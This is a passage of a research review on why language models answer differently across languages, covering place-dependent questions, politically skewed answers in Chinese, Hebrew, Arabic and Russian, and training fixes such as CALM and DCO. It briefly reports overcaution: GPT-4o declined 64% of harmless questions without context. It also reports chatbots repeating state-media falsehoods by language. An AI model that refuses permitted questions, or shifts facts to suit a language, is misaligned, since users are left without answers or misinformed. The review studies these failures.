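A question in Japanese very probably comes from someone in Japan. Other languages are much weaker evidence of where the person is. French is an official language of 29 countries, according to Mor-Lan and colleagues. *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions* (2026) points out that a medical question in Spanish could come from a doctor in Madrid, a health worker in rural Oaxaca or a patient in Buenos Aires. Clinical practice differs between these three places.

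Language and country also don't match when one country uses several languages. Luxembourg has three official languages, and *Identity-Aware Large Language Models require Cultural Reasoning* (2025) notes that many of its residents are foreigners and that many workers commute from France, Belgium and Germany. A question in French about income tax could concern Luxembourg, France or, for a commuter, both.

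If a model must give a single answer without knowing the place, the answer most likely to be right is

$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_{a} \sum_{p \,:\, g(q,p) = a} P(p \mid \ell),$$

where $P(p \mid \ell)$ is the probability that someone writing in language $\ell$ means place $p$. Suppose half the people who ask for the emergency number in Spanish need 911, 20% need 112 and the rest need other numbers. The best guess is 911, and it is wrong for half of them. If 95% of those who ask in Japanese mean Japan, the same policy is wrong for only 5%.

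The errors also affect some speakers more than others. A Spaniard gets the wrong number every time. Migrants have the same problem even when their language is closely tied to one country, since a Japanese speaker living in Brazil will keep getting answers about Japan.

*The Culture Funnel* (2026) labels prompts under a stricter rule that forbids inferring a location just because the user didn't write in English. "Hola, cómo estás?" has an unknown location, while a request for an email to a boss in Korea counts as Korean. The rule is sensible for labelling data, but a model that ignored language altogether would lose useful evidence.

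### When custom conflicts with medical evidence

In some places, families traditionally give a child with diarrhoea less to drink, but medical evidence supports giving more. A model that follows local custom would therefore give dangerous advice in some languages. The correct answer varies with place when a parent asks what people there usually do, but mostly not when the parent asks what will help the child.

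The answer to the second question still depends partly on where the parent lives. The parent may need to know which treatments a local pharmacy sells, whom to call and when to go to a clinic. A good reply might also mention the custom, because a parent who has heard the opposite advice from a grandmother needs a reason not to follow it. The wording and practical details can therefore vary while the medical claim stays the same.

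Models don't reliably distinguish questions whose answers should vary by language from those whose answers should stay the same. *Language Models Entangle Language and Culture* (2026) reports that even general requests for advice got culturally different answers in different languages. Some of that variation may be harmless or helpful, but it isn't safe to assume so for medical questions.

### GeoMLAMA and BLEnD: correct answers by country

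To score place-dependent questions, test builders need a correct answer for each country. *GeoMLAMA* (Yin, Bansal and colleagues, 2022) recruited people from the United States, China, India, Iran and Kenya. The researchers chose 16 topics common to all five cultures, such as wedding dresses and staple foods, and wrote fill-in-the-blank prompts. Annotators who knew each country supplied the answers. The researchers then surveyed people about their own countries and kept the answers that most respondents supported. The survey got only 33 responses, an average of six or seven per country.

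The original prompts name the country, as in "In traditional Chinese weddings, the color of wedding dress is usually ___". The correct answer is red in every language, so a model should answer every translation the same way. *A Systematic Evaluation* removed phrases like "In China", leaving the model to infer the country from the language. After this change, 100 of the 125 questions had different correct answers in English and Chinese. The number was 80 for English and Hindi, 60 for English and Persian, and 60 for English and Swahili.

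These shares are weak evidence about questions in general, because Yin and colleagues picked topics that vary. The 125 questions are probably 25 questions in five wordings each, because GeoMLAMA has five wordings of every prompt and all the counts are multiples of five.

*BLEnD* (Myung, Lee and colleagues, 2024) covers everyday life more broadly. It has 500 questions on subjects such as food, sport and family, which people from 16 countries and regions answered in 13 languages. One question is about a common snack for preschool children. Five people from each place normally answered each question, giving up to three answers each, and local reviewers removed invalid answers and merged different wordings of the same answer.

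On average, only 3.16 of the five annotators gave the most popular answer. Customs vary within a country, so naming the country often doesn't leave a single correct answer. BLEnD therefore accepts any answer that at least one annotator gave, and $g(q, p)$ in the notation above becomes a set of acceptable answers. A model can then give different answers in two languages and be correct in both, as it can when asked the nationality of someone with two passports.

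BLEnD's questions name the country, so the language they are asked in shouldn't affect whether a model gets them right, but it did. For places with well-resourced languages, such as Spain and China, models scored higher in the local language. For Ethiopia, Azerbaijan and West Java, they scored higher in English. Part of the difference may come from the scoring program, which looks for matching words and can miss unfamiliar word forms.

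Even when a question names the country, the model may know little about it. When asked in Korean, GPT-4 scored 31.6 percentage points lower on questions about North Korea than on those about South Korea, and it often answered questions about the North from a South Korean point of view. In Spanish, its scores for Spain and Mexico differed by only 4.35 points.

Arabic poses a further difficulty because researchers have paired it with different countries. BLEnD uses Algeria, while Aggarwal and colleagues used Saudi Arabia. If a test omitted the country names and marked Arabic answers against a single Arabic-speaking country, the correct answers would depend on which country the test builder had picked.

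### What "culturally sensitive" means in Global-MMLU

In *Global MMLU*, Singh, Romanou and colleagues (2024) had 200 annotators review 2,850 questions from the original English MMLU, 50 from each of its 57 subjects. At least three annotators read each question and marked whether answering it required knowledge of a culture, a region or an English dialect. A label counted if at least half of a question's annotators applied it.

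Of the 2,850 questions, 792 (28%) received at least one label and so counted as culturally sensitive. The share was 68% in the humanities and about 3% in science, technology and mathematics. Among questions that required regional knowledge, 84.9% concerned North America or Europe.

The 28% of questions were labeled as requiring knowledge of a particular place or culture, but their answers need not differ between languages. A question about American history requires knowledge of the United States, yet its answer is the same in Korean. MMLU's questions on moral scenarios specify American moral standards, so their answers shouldn't change with the language either. Exempting all 792 labeled questions from the requirement that answers match across languages would therefore excuse many real failures. The labels are better suited to showing whose culture a translated test covers.

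### Which place do models assume?

For LocQA, Mor-Lan and colleagues asked 32 models 44 questions in 12 languages, without any instructions. Annotators had listed the correct answers for 49 combinations of language and country. In languages other than English, the models gave the American answer, alone or with others, 50% of the time. The expected rate was 26%, based on how often the correct answer for a country where people speak the language matches the American one. For example, LocQA gives the legal drinking age as 21 in both Indonesia and the United States. The excess ranged from about zero for Falcon 3 to 42 percentage points for Grok 4.

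Most of this excess doesn't mean that the models assumed the user was American. In 17.5% of responses, the model gave the correct local answer and added the American one. In 8.7%, it chose an answer that was valid in the United States and in some countries where people speak the language, but not in others. Only 6.5% of responses replaced the local answer with the American one, as when a model answered a French question about "the constitution" with the 1787 signing of the U.S. Constitution.

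Some of the added answers also seem reasonable. Asked in Korean for "my" international dialling code, one model replied that the code depended on the location and listed those for Korea, the United States and Canada, and Japan. LocQA counts this towards American bias, though it is a fair reply to someone whose location is unknown.

Within a language, the models favoured larger countries. In Spanish, they gave answers valid for Mexico, Spain, Argentina and the United States more often than expected, and those for Honduras, Bolivia, Nicaragua and El Salvador less often. In English, they gave answers valid for Australia, New Zealand and South Africa less often than expected. The baseline gives each country equal weight, so even a model that guessed the user's country as well as possible would look biased, because Mexico has far more Spanish speakers than Honduras. Whether to call that unfair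 depends on whether the goal is to treat countries equally or to serve as many people as possible.

Legal and administrative questions show the effect of language more clearly. In *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, Wang and Suresh (2026) gave seven American and Chinese models 60 short prompts in English and Chinese, such as "Legal protections for freedom of expression". A bilingual annotator recorded which country's rules each reply mainly used. The table combines the results from all seven models.

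| Instruction to the model | English prompts answered with US rules (%) | Chinese prompts answered with Chinese rules (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24 | 51 |
| Be helpful, direct and concise | 25 | 45 |
| Give only one answer | 74.5 | 53.3 |

When the models were not pressed to choose a country, most of their English replies compared countries or stayed general. In Chinese, the models assumed China about half the time, whatever the instruction. A Chinese speaker in Singapore or Canada is therefore more likely to get the wrong country's rules than you would expect from the English results. All seven models showed the same tendency, wherever their developers were based.

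The models rarely applied American rules to Chinese prompts, which seems to conflict with LocQA. The results probably differ because LocQA counts any American answer in a reply, while Wang and Suresh recorded only the main country. Their prompts are also bare phrases, and real users often provide more context.

Small clues about a user's country can make a large difference to a model's answers. Veselovsky and colleagues asked seven models two-option questions about matters such as common names and cities. Accuracy was usually more than 10 points higher when the question was in English with a statement such as "I live in Turkey" than when it was in the local language with no country named. The gap reached 68 points for one small model in Bengali. The two prompts also differ in language, so poor Bengali may explain part of that gap. But adding one local word to the prompt, such as the name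 of a dish or a currency, greatly reduced the gap.

A country stated in the prompt generally affects a model's answer more than the prompt's language does. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) found this for advice that touches on individualism and duty to family or community. The language still moved Claude's answers towards collectivist values and Gemini's towards personal autonomy.

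Two tests give conflicting evidence about how much context the language itself supplies. In *CulturALL* (2026), translating culturally specific tasks into English lowered accuracy by about eight points, perhaps because the original language was a clue to the setting. In *XL-SafetyBench* (2026), average scores for cultural sensitivity in seven countries were almost identical in English and the local language (47.5% in both). However, scores were higher in the local language for Spain, France and Germany, and higher in English for Turkey, Korea, India and Japan.

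### What should a model do when the place is missing?

There are four main policies, which would handle the tipping question as follows:

| Policy | Reply in English | Reply in Japanese |
|---|---|---|
| Infer the place from the language | Yes | No |
| Ask the user | Which country are you eating in? | The same |
| State the variation | Yes in the United States, no in Japan | The same |
| Answer the same everywhere | Follow local custom | The same |

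Of the four approaches, only inferring the place from the language violates the original requirement. The other three give the same reply in both languages, so a model can answer place-dependent questions consistently.

The best argument for inferring the place is that it gives most people a short, correct answer. People do the same with each other, and few Japanese diners want to read about restaurants in Chicago. But it can give migrants, travellers and people in smaller countries the wrong answer. Wang and Suresh point out that these users must usually find the error themselves, which is hard for someone new to a country's tax system. English speakers can get wrong answers too. Wang and Suresh cite a report that accountants had to correct AI-generated advice that applied American tax rules to Canadians.

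Asking the user is the only policy that can give everyone a short answer for the right place. But it takes time, and users may not know which details matter, for example when a rule depends on the province. A cautious model can also become tiresome. In Veselovsky and colleagues' test, GPT-4o declined to answer 64% of the questions about cities when it had no cultural context, although a guess would have done no harm.

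Explaining how the answer varies helps people who don't realise that it does, and lets them find the answer that applies to them. This works well when there are two or three possible answers. With 20 Spanish-speaking countries, the model has to produce a long list or choose which countries to include, and LocQA suggests that it will often include the United States whether or not that helps.

Models should give the same answer everywhere on fixed facts and the core of medical advice. On tipping or taxes, because the rules differ by country, a single answer will either fit only one country or be too vague to use. A model's default answer may not be neutral either, since *Contextualized Evaluations* (Malaviya, Chang and colleagues, 2024) found signs that default answers best suit people in rich Western democracies.

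Wang and Suresh recommend that models ask for the location or, if they answer first, state at the start which country the answer covers. "In Japan, no" is only two words longer than "no", and a reader who is going to New York can see that it may not apply there. Naming the country seems the best default for low-stakes questions, because it is almost as convenient as a bare guess and lets the reader notice when the guess is wrong.

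When a mistake would be expensive, asking first makes more sense. Roughly, it is worthwhile if

$$(1 - P)\,L > c,$$

where $P$ is the probability that the best guess is right, $L$ is the cost of a wrong answer and $c$ is the cost of asking. A wrong tip costs a little embarrassment, so the model can guess and name the country. A wrong tax rule can cost a great deal, and a user filling in a tax return can spare a moment to name the country. Emergency numbers are different again, because both the error and the delay could be fatal. There the model should give the likeliest numbers at once, each with its country.

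## Do answers to politically contested questions change with the language?

When a user asks a politically contested question in a country's language, models tend to lean towards the position of that country's government. One such question is whether China is an autocracy. The answer doesn't depend on where the user lives, as advice on tipping in a restaurant does, but people disagree about it, and China's government restricts what anyone there can publish about it.

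### Questions about China

The most thorough research on this is *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, published in *Nature* in May 2026. Waight, Yang and colleagues asked ChatGPT and Claude the same questions about Chinese leaders and institutions in Chinese and English. The versions were GPT-4o and Claude Opus, according to Osmonbekov (2026) in Fortune. Nine annotators compared the answers blind and judged the answer to the question asked in Chinese more favourable to China 75.3% of the time. On questions that weren't about China, the result was no different from chance, according to UC San Diego's *Governments May Shape What AI Chatbots Say*.

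If a model's answers varied only at random, they would seem more favourable in Chinese half the time, so variation between repeated answers can't explain the 75%. A general tendency to sound more positive in Chinese can't explain it either, because that would have affected the other questions too.

The figure measures how often the Chinese answer was more favourable, but not by how much. It would be 75% if language made a clear difference on half the questions and none on the rest, where annotators would have to guess. It could also be 75% if language made a slight difference on every question. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026) gives a rate that is easier to interpret. The models it tested, which take images as well as text, framed 16.0% of their replies to Chinese prompts and 5.9% of their replies to English ones in line with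 the Chinese state's position.

*Mapping Geopolitical Bias in 11 Large Language Models* (2025) also found that all 11 models were more pro-China in Mandarin than in English, wherever their developers were based. The *Nature* study spent almost a year and a half in review, and its models were obsolete by the end, so the researchers reran the tests on newer models, including ones from DeepSeek and xAI. The findings held, according to their article in Good Authority, *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*.

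### The link to state media

Waight and colleagues trace the difference to state-controlled media in the text that models learn from. They searched CulturaX, a large open collection of web text, and found 3.1 million Chinese documents that closely match the wording of Chinese state media. That is 1.64% of the Chinese documents, about 41 times the rate for Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mention political leaders or institutions, up to 24% matched. According to UC San Diego, only about 12% of the matches came from known government or news sites, so a developer who blocked those sites would still take in most of this material.

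Companies don't publish their training data, so the researchers looked for traces of it by giving commercial models the first half of distinctive phrases from state media. The models completed 3–10% of the phrases correctly, at least as high a rate as for phrases from ordinary web pages.

They then ran an experiment on Llama 2 13B, an open model. After further training on as few as 6,400 state media documents, it gave a more pro-government answer than the original model nearly 80% of the time when asked in Chinese. For example, it said that China was a democracy, where the original model had called it "an autocratic country". Training on other Chinese text had a weaker effect. As the researchers acknowledge, the experiment probably exaggerates the influence of state media, because models are more affected by documents they have seen recently.

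The last part of the study covers 37 countries whose main language is spoken mostly within their borders. In countries with less press freedom, models tended to be more favourable to the government in the local language than in English, but the difference was small in countries with a freer press. This is a correlation, and countries with little press freedom may differ in other relevant ways, such as how much text exists in their languages.

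Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, argue that bias for or against countries comes from post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into a chatbot. They compared seven small open models before and after this stage. Each model read about invented clashes between two countries and chose which side had acted more justifiably. Before post-training, six of the seven were close to neutral in English. Afterwards, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 favoured China at odds of about 18 to 1.

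This conflicts with the *Nature* study less than it seems. Bladon and Bent's main result is about how much a model favours China overall, while Waight and colleagues' is about the difference between languages. Bladon and Bent's figures give the *Nature* study some support on that difference. Before post-training, all seven models were more favourable to China in Chinese than in English, though most only slightly. After post-training, five of the seven still were. It seems possible that training text creates a small difference between languages and that post-training then changes it in ways that depend on the developer.

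### Death tolls and false claims

Some contested questions have a true answer that people dispute because it embarrasses someone. In *How user language affects conflict fatality estimates in ChatGPT*, Steinert and Kazenwadel (2025) asked GPT-3.5, the model behind early versions of ChatGPT, how many people had died in each of 50 randomly chosen Israeli airstrikes on Palestinians and 50 randomly chosen Turkish airstrikes on Kurds. They asked about each strike 50 times in the attacker's language and 50 times in the language of the people attacked.

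The estimates were higher in Arabic than in Hebrew, and higher in Kurdish than in Turkish. The Jerusalem Post quotes Steinert as saying the Arabic figures were 34% higher on average, while the paper describes the Hebrew figures as 34% lower. Strictly, neither is right, because the formula divides the difference by the mean of the two figures. If the model estimated 117 deaths in Arabic and 83 in Hebrew, the formula would give 34%, but the Arabic figure would be 41% higher than the Hebrew one, and the Hebrew figure 29% lower than the Arabic one.

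The model also denied that a strike had happened, or described a different event, 50 times in Hebrew and seven times in Arabic. When asked in Turkish about Turkish strikes, it often mentioned 13 Turks whom Kurdish militants had killed in a cave.

GPT-3.5 does not seem to have been repeating what each side's newspapers had printed. Where Steinert and Kazenwadel could find Arabic news reports of the strikes, the death tolls matched those in an international database, but GPT-3.5's figures were too high in both languages. The model had apparently confused the strikes with deadlier and more famous ones, which people write about more in the victims' language. GPT-4 showed the same pattern on ten strikes from each conflict, though it gave fewer figures. Both models are now outdated, so we can infer little about current chatbots from these percentages.

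NewsGuard's *AI's Multilingual Failure* (2025) covers false claims in the news more broadly. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, tested ten chatbots in seven languages:

| Language | Failure rate (%) |
|---|---|
| Russian | 55 |
| Chinese | 51 |
| Spanish | 48 |
| German | 43 |
| English | 43 |
| Italian | 39 |
| French | 34 |

NewsGuard's *AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots Multilingual Edition* (2025) counts a reply as a failure if it contains a false claim or doesn't answer the question. A chatbot that doesn't answer in Russian therefore scores as badly as one that repeats Kremlin propaganda. NewsGuard also sells AI companies data for fixing this problem, so it has a financial interest in finding failures.

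A newer audit by the company counts falsehoods separately. Lin and Blachez (2026), in *Chinese State-Sponsored Content Dominates the Mandarin Media Ecosystem*, tested 11 chatbots on ten false claims that favour China. In reply to typical users' questions, the chatbots repeated the claims 33% of the time in Mandarin and 24% in English. Mistral's chatbot, for instance, said in Mandarin that millions of Taiwanese had signed a petition to impeach their president, citing China's state news agency, Xinhua, but said in English that there was no credible evidence of this. So a chatbot that searches the web can pick up state media claims that were never in its training text.

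The results for individual chatbots are much less certain, because each is based on only 20 replies per language. ChatGPT, Gemini and Inflection's Pi did worse in English than in Mandarin.

### Values and tone

Answers about values seem to vary less. In *Do AIs think differently in different languages?*, Piper (2025) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a DeepSeek model 15 questions in English and five other languages. She based the questions on the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries about their beliefs, and paid human translators. She asked every question three times in each language to see how much the answers varied when the language stayed the same.

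Most answers were very similar. In every language, the models rejected the idea that a son's education matters more than a daughter's, and told a woman whose husband had hit her that it wasn't her fault. Some differences that looked cultural did not hold across models. Asked in Chinese which qualities children should learn, ChatGPT put good manners first, which fits a stereotype about Chinese culture. But DeepSeek, also asked in Chinese, consistently chose tolerance and respect for others.

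Piper's results don't contradict the *Nature* study, because few of her fifteen questions concerned a government, and fifteen are too few to detect small shifts. Answers did differ on one question that came close to that subject, in which a user planned to join a protest against new labour laws. DeepSeek was supportive in English but reliably tried to talk the user out of it in Chinese.

Tone varies more. For Anthropic's *Claude's values across models and languages*, published in July 2026, the company analysed 309,815 conversations in 20 languages in which users had given Claude a subjective task. According to The Week's *Why AI behaves differently in different languages*, the conversations took place over two weeks in May. Claude itself labelled which of 339 values its replies expressed, such as encouragement or accuracy. The researchers then looked for values that tend to appear together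 and reduced them to four scales, which capture 15% of the variation:

- deference or caution
- warmth or rigour
- depth or brevity
- candour or execution (admitting uncertainty or delivering a polished result)

Claude's responses differed most between languages in warmth and rigour. Claude was warmest in Hindi and Arabic, where it joked more and praised users' ideas. It was most rigorous in English and Russian, where it more often challenged assumptions and asked for evidence.

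In these conversations, Hindi and Russian speakers bring Claude different problems, not translations of the same ones, so its replies would differ even if it treated both languages identically. Suppose Claude is warm in 60% of conversations about personal troubles and 20% of those about business, whatever the language. If personal troubles make up 70% of the conversations in one language and 30% in another, Claude will be warm in 48% of conversations in the first language and 32% in the second.

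Anthropic adjusted for the task, the topic and the values that users expressed, which should remove much of this effect. But a label as broad as "business" can't separate a nervous student's first idea from a banker's tenth. Adjusting for users' values can also hide a real difference, because a user may become friendlier in response to a friendly reply. And since Claude did the labelling, it may have applied the labels differently in Hindi and Russian. Translating a sample of the users' messages and sending Claude both versions would avoid the first two problems.

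The study's great advantage over Piper's is that real people wrote the messages. It shows fairly well what speakers of each language get from Claude, but not how much of the difference comes from the language itself.

### Does a different answer respect the audience?

One could argue that such differences respect the audience, because people in different societies see the world differently and a model that answers everyone the same way forces one society's outlook on the rest. How well this argument works depends on the question.

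A model should not change a casualty count with the language. The number of people who died in an Israeli airstrike is the same in Hebrew as in Arabic, and giving Israelis a lower figure misinforms them about what their own air force did. Often nobody knows the true number, and the two sides publish different ones. A model should then give both figures, with their sources, in both languages.

Border disputes are harder to assess because there may be no agreed answer. Li, Haider and Callison-Burch (2023), in *This Land is {Your, My} Land*, asked GPT-4 which country each of 251 disputed territories belongs to, in the languages of the countries that claim it. For territories with a known controller, GPT-4 named the country in control 76.9% of the time in that country's language and 63.2% of the time in rival claimants' languages. It said Crimea belonged to Russia when asked in Russian and to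 Ukraine when asked in Ukrainian.

They accept that tailoring answers to the language can be right for questions about customs, but not for questions about borders. Wedding dresses can be red in China and white in the United States, but two countries can't both be the sole owner of a territory.

Much of the conflict over Crimea comes from the vagueness of "belongs to". Russia has controlled the peninsula since 2014, while most of the world considers it part of Ukraine. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) reports that Russian media stress control of territory and Ukrainian media stress international recognition. A model can avoid choosing between them by answering both questions:

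| Question | Answer in every language |
|---|---|
| Who controls Crimea? | Russia |
| Whose is it under Russian law? | Russia's |
| Whose is it under Ukrainian law? | Ukraine's |
| Which country do most states consider it part of? | Ukraine |

This works like naming the country in a question about tipping. The table gives Russian and Ukrainian readers the same facts to argue from, though it doesn't settle who should have Crimea.

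The sources a model is given affect whether its answers agree across languages. In *Multilingual Retrieval Augmented Generation for Culturally-Sensitive Tasks*, Li, Luo and colleagues (2024) gave models Wikipedia passages about disputed territories. When the passages were only in the language of the question, GPT-4o-mini's agreement between languages fell from 78.6% to 71.7%. Across the models tested, agreement was generally higher when the passages came from several relevant languages than when they came only from the question's language.

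Scoring such answers is contentious too. In *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models*, Ko (2026) asked 17 models ten questions about Taiwan in Chinese and English. Ko is a member of Taiwan's parliament, and an answer had to acknowledge Taiwan's sovereignty to pass. Under the written rules, an answer containing the phrase "One China principle" failed, even if it only reported Beijing's position. Ko concludes that 15 of the models differed by language, but two of those 15 got identical results in both languages. Llama 3.3 70B passed nine of the ten questions in each, and Qwen3 Max passed none.

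### Questions of value

The argument from respect is strongest for questions of value, such as whether a family that can afford only one degree should favour its son. Piper rejects it even here. She thinks a daughter deserves an education as much as a son does, and that a model is right to say so in any language. She also likes the idea of people everywhere sharing one reality instead of living in separate bubbles.

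Even someone who thinks there are no universal answers has reason to doubt that a model's answers should depend on the language of the question. Hindi speakers disagree about daughters, and the person asking may be the daughter. If advice should fit the asker's values, a model should go by what the asker says those values are. Language is a particularly bad guide to values where a government controls the press, because the training text then reflects what people could publish, which may not be what they believe.

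The case against giving the same answer in every language is that the answer has to reflect someone's view, which most people may not share. One of Piper's survey questions was whether people who dress or identify as the opposite sex should be treated like anyone else. The models typically agreed strongly, but only 12% of people in the survey did. A model that gives this answer in six languages spreads a minority view very widely. This doesn't trouble Piper because she thinks the view is correct, but people who disagree can reasonably object to a few companies deciding the matter for everyone.

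English answers can be biased too. Waight and colleagues compared Chinese answers with English ones, so their result could equally mean that the models are harsher on China in English. Bladon and Bent found that post-training made all three Western models in their study less favourable to China in English. Making the Chinese answers match the English ones would therefore remove the inconsistency but could leave both biased.

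A model can be consistent without taking a side by explaining in every language what people disagree about and why. That seems right for abortion, on which Piper's models typically declined in any language to say whether they agreed or disagreed. But it would be a terrible reply to the woman whose husband hit her. Someone has to decide which questions should get a neutral explanation, and it is better to decide openly than to let it depend on what text happens to exist in each language.

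OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) states that when ChatGPT is adapted to different countries, "localization may affect language or tone" but not the substance or balance of facts. This rule clearly forbids the conflicting death tolls and allows a joke in Hindi. It is harder to apply to one of Anthropic's examples, in which two people ask for feedback on the same business plan, one in Hindi and one in Russian. If Claude is encouraging in Hindi and critical in Russian, the two people may form different ideas of how good the plan is, even if the replies contain the same facts.

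## Why do models answer differently, and can training remove the difference?

A model that answers a question correctly in English but wrongly in Chinese may have recalled the fact both times and failed to put it into Chinese, or it may have learned the fact only in English. Researchers have found evidence of both. The cause matters a lot for fixing the problem, because linking a question to knowledge the model already has should be much easier than teaching it every fact again in every language.

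### Recalled and then lost

A model passes text through a stack of layers and normally converts only the last layer's output into a token. A tool called the logit lens applies the same conversion to an earlier layer's output, which gives a rough picture of what the model would have written if it had stopped at that layer.

Wang, Adel and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Multilinguality*, used the logit lens on two older open models, Llama 2 7B and BLOOM-560M. When asked in Chinese for the capital of Canada, Llama 2 answers "Toronto", but the leading candidate in its middle layers is the English word "Ottawa". The model loses the correct answer in the last few layers, while switching to Chinese.

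Across 2,619 facts, Llama 2 tended to go through three stages. It first identified the kind of fact the question was about, such as a capital. Between layers 12 and 28 it arrived at the answer, and in the next few layers it switched to the language of the question. To check that the middle layers hold the fact itself and not just the kind of fact, the researchers compared the model's internal states across languages. States for the capital of Canada in one language and the capital of Spain in another were similar at first but diverged from layer 12 onward. States for the same fact in two languages stayed similar until about layer 28.

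The shared form differs between models. It looks like English in Llama 2, whose training text was about 90% English. In BLOOM, which was trained on a more even mix of languages, the middle layers produce words from several European languages.

*Paths Not Taken* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested Llama 3.2 3B on facts in six languages and found that a smaller share of errors arises in this last step than the Ottawa example suggests. The correct English answer became the leading candidate in the middle layers in only 21.7% of the errors. The two studies don't really conflict, because Wang and colleagues looked at failures on questions that the model gets right in English. Lu and colleagues counted every error, which must include some on facts that a model this small doesn't know in any language.

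The logit lens alone is weak evidence, since it shows only which words an internal state resembles, so Lu and colleagues tested their account by changing the model's internal states. They averaged the states while the model translated single words, subtracted the average while it recalled facts, and added the result to the state at layer 21. This push towards translating should help if the failure lies in switching languages. It raised the share of correct final answers from 39.6% to 67.7% in cases where the English answer in the middle layers was correct.

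A second intervention, at layer 3, strengthened the recall step. Together, the two interventions raised accuracy by an average of 19 points across five languages. Putting five worked examples in the prompt raised it even more, so the method is more useful as an experiment than as a practical way to improve accuracy.

Wang and colleagues tried skipping the faulty layers. For each language, they fitted a linear map, $h_{\text{last}} \approx W h_n + b$, which predicts the final state from the state a few layers earlier. They fitted it only on questions that the model had answered correctly. Using this shortcut on all the questions raised Llama 2's average accuracy from 71.5% to 76.1% and BLOOM's from 43.2% to 51.7%, but most of the errors remained.

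### Stored for one language

For other facts, models never form a representation that all languages share. *Beyond the Rosetta Stone* (2025) reports a controlled study in which models learned facts in one language and made up wrong answers in another. It found that these models had formed separate representations of a fact for each language very early in training. The split depended on how informative a text's language was to the model and how easily the model could detect that language. This may be why facts transfer more easily between languages that share a script, as they did in ECLeKTic.

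Researchers can also look for separate storage by damaging a model. *Alignment without Transfer* (2026) took facts that a model knew in two languages, found the neurons that supported each fact in one language, and switched them off. It left out answers such as "Paris" that look the same in both languages. Recall in the other language fell more than it did when neurons for an unrelated fact were switched off, so the languages share some of the storage. But recall generally fell far more in the first language than in the other, so they don't share all of it.

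Knowledge editing changes a model's parameters to replace one stored fact with another, but an edit made in one language often has no effect in another. *CLM-Bench* (2026) offers a geometric explanation. An edit moves the model's internal state in some direction, and the directions that change the answer in the two languages are nearly perpendicular, so moving along one produces almost no movement along the other.

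*LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) reports that even within a language, different parameters support the same fact when the task changes. Some of the separation between Chinese and English may therefore be no different from the separation between a quiz question and a fill-in-the-blank sentence, so it does not establish that models store facts separately for each language. The paper describes the question of whether facts sit in shared or language-specific parameters as largely unanswered.

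Piratla and colleagues think that answers in the second language mostly vary more. If they are right, the gap could arise without the model failing to translate or storing knowledge separately for each language, and combining several answers should narrow it. In their tests, combining answers raised transfer between languages by up to 12 points.

### Reaching a fact through another language

If a model has learned a fact but can't recall it in Japanese, it may be able to recall it through another language. Diskind and colleagues tested this without changing the models. They wrote the whole prompt in the language of the question and either told the model which language to think in or let it choose. The table shows the gain in percentage points over simply answering the question.

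| How the model answers | Gain on CLIKE (common facts) | Gain on ECLeKTic (facts recorded in one language) |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons in the language of the question | 7 | 6 |
| Reasons in English | 12 | 9 |
| Considers where the fact comes from, then chooses a language | 16 | 15 |
| Does this 13 times and takes a vote | 20 | 21 |

Using English helps, as one would expect if models store many facts in a form close to English. But it isn't always the best choice, particularly for facts that few people have written about in English.

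It is less clear that the improvement comes from considering the fact's origin. On CLIKE, a model that chose its own language did just as well (70.6% correct, against 70.4%). On ECLeKTic, considering the origin gave 53.1%, while telling the model the true source language gave 51.0%, so knowing the right language can't explain the whole benefit. Perhaps thinking about where an obscure lawyer lived also helps the model recall other facts about him.

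These results also count against the idea that the problem is mostly random variation. When the model reasoned 13 times in the language of the question and combined the answers, it got 61% or 64% right on CLIKE, depending on how it combined them. Reasoning once in that language gave 62%. Voting should have helped much more if the right answer had usually been the most common one, so for many of these facts the model's most common answer in the language of the question was evidently wrong.

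Majority voting across languages also misses many correct answers. The model was right in at least one of 13 languages on 86% of the CLIKE questions, but the majority answer was right on only 72%. Part of that 86% is luck, because more attempts give the model more chances to guess correctly. When it answered 13 times in the language of the question, at least one answer was right on 76% of the questions. The ten-point difference between 76% and 86% is a better estimate of what changing the language adds.

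Letting a model take a detour costs extra computation on every question. Training could, in principle, make the detour unnecessary.

### Training towards the English answer or the majority answer

The simplest method treats the model's English answer as the correct one. *A Systematic Evaluation of Cross-Lingual Consistency Enhancement Methods in Multilingual Language Models*, published in September 2026, describes the version it tested:

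1. Ask the model a question in English and in another language.
2. If the answers differ, translate the English answer into the other language.
3. Train the model to prefer the translated answer to its own, using direct preference optimisation, the technique that also appeared in safety training.

The training doesn't require gold answers. But where the model is right in Hindi and wrong in English, as it may well be about an Indian sports organisation, it learns to repeat the English mistake in Hindi.

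CALM, short for crosslingual self-aligning ability of language models, has a model answer the same question in many languages and picks the most common answer. It then trains the model to prefer that answer in every language where it gave a different one. The method needs at least three languages, and it works only if the most common answer is usually right.

In the September comparison, the majority answer was right about half the time, ranging from 38.6% to 59.5% depending on the model and the test. Liu and colleagues attribute the errors to languages such as Swahili and Yoruba, in which most of the models they tested were guessing and added noise to the vote. The figure isn't quite as bad as it sounds, because CALM produces a training example only when some language disagrees with the majority, which leaves out the easy questions that the model gets right in every language. The important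 question is whether the majority answer is right more often than the answer it replaces, and the comparison doesn't report that.

### Direct consistency optimization

Liu and colleagues' method, direct consistency optimization (DCO), adjusts the model's probabilities for all the candidate answers, not just the top one. A language in which the model is confident therefore has more influence than one in which it is uncertain.

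Write $\rho(y \mid x)$ for the probability that the original model gives answer $y$ to question $x$, and $R(y \mid x)$ for the probability that the round trip through the other language ends in $y$. The aim is to find a new model $\pi$ that minimises, for each question,

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \rho) \;-\; \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[\log R(y \mid x)\big].$$

The Kullback–Leibler term keeps the new model close to the original. The other term rewards answers that the original model would also give by way of the other language, and $\beta$ sets how much this counts. Both terms are averages over the new model's answers, so they combine into

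$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\rho(y \mid x)\, R(y \mid x)^{\beta}}\right],$$

which is smallest when $\pi$ is proportional to the denominator. The best possible model is therefore

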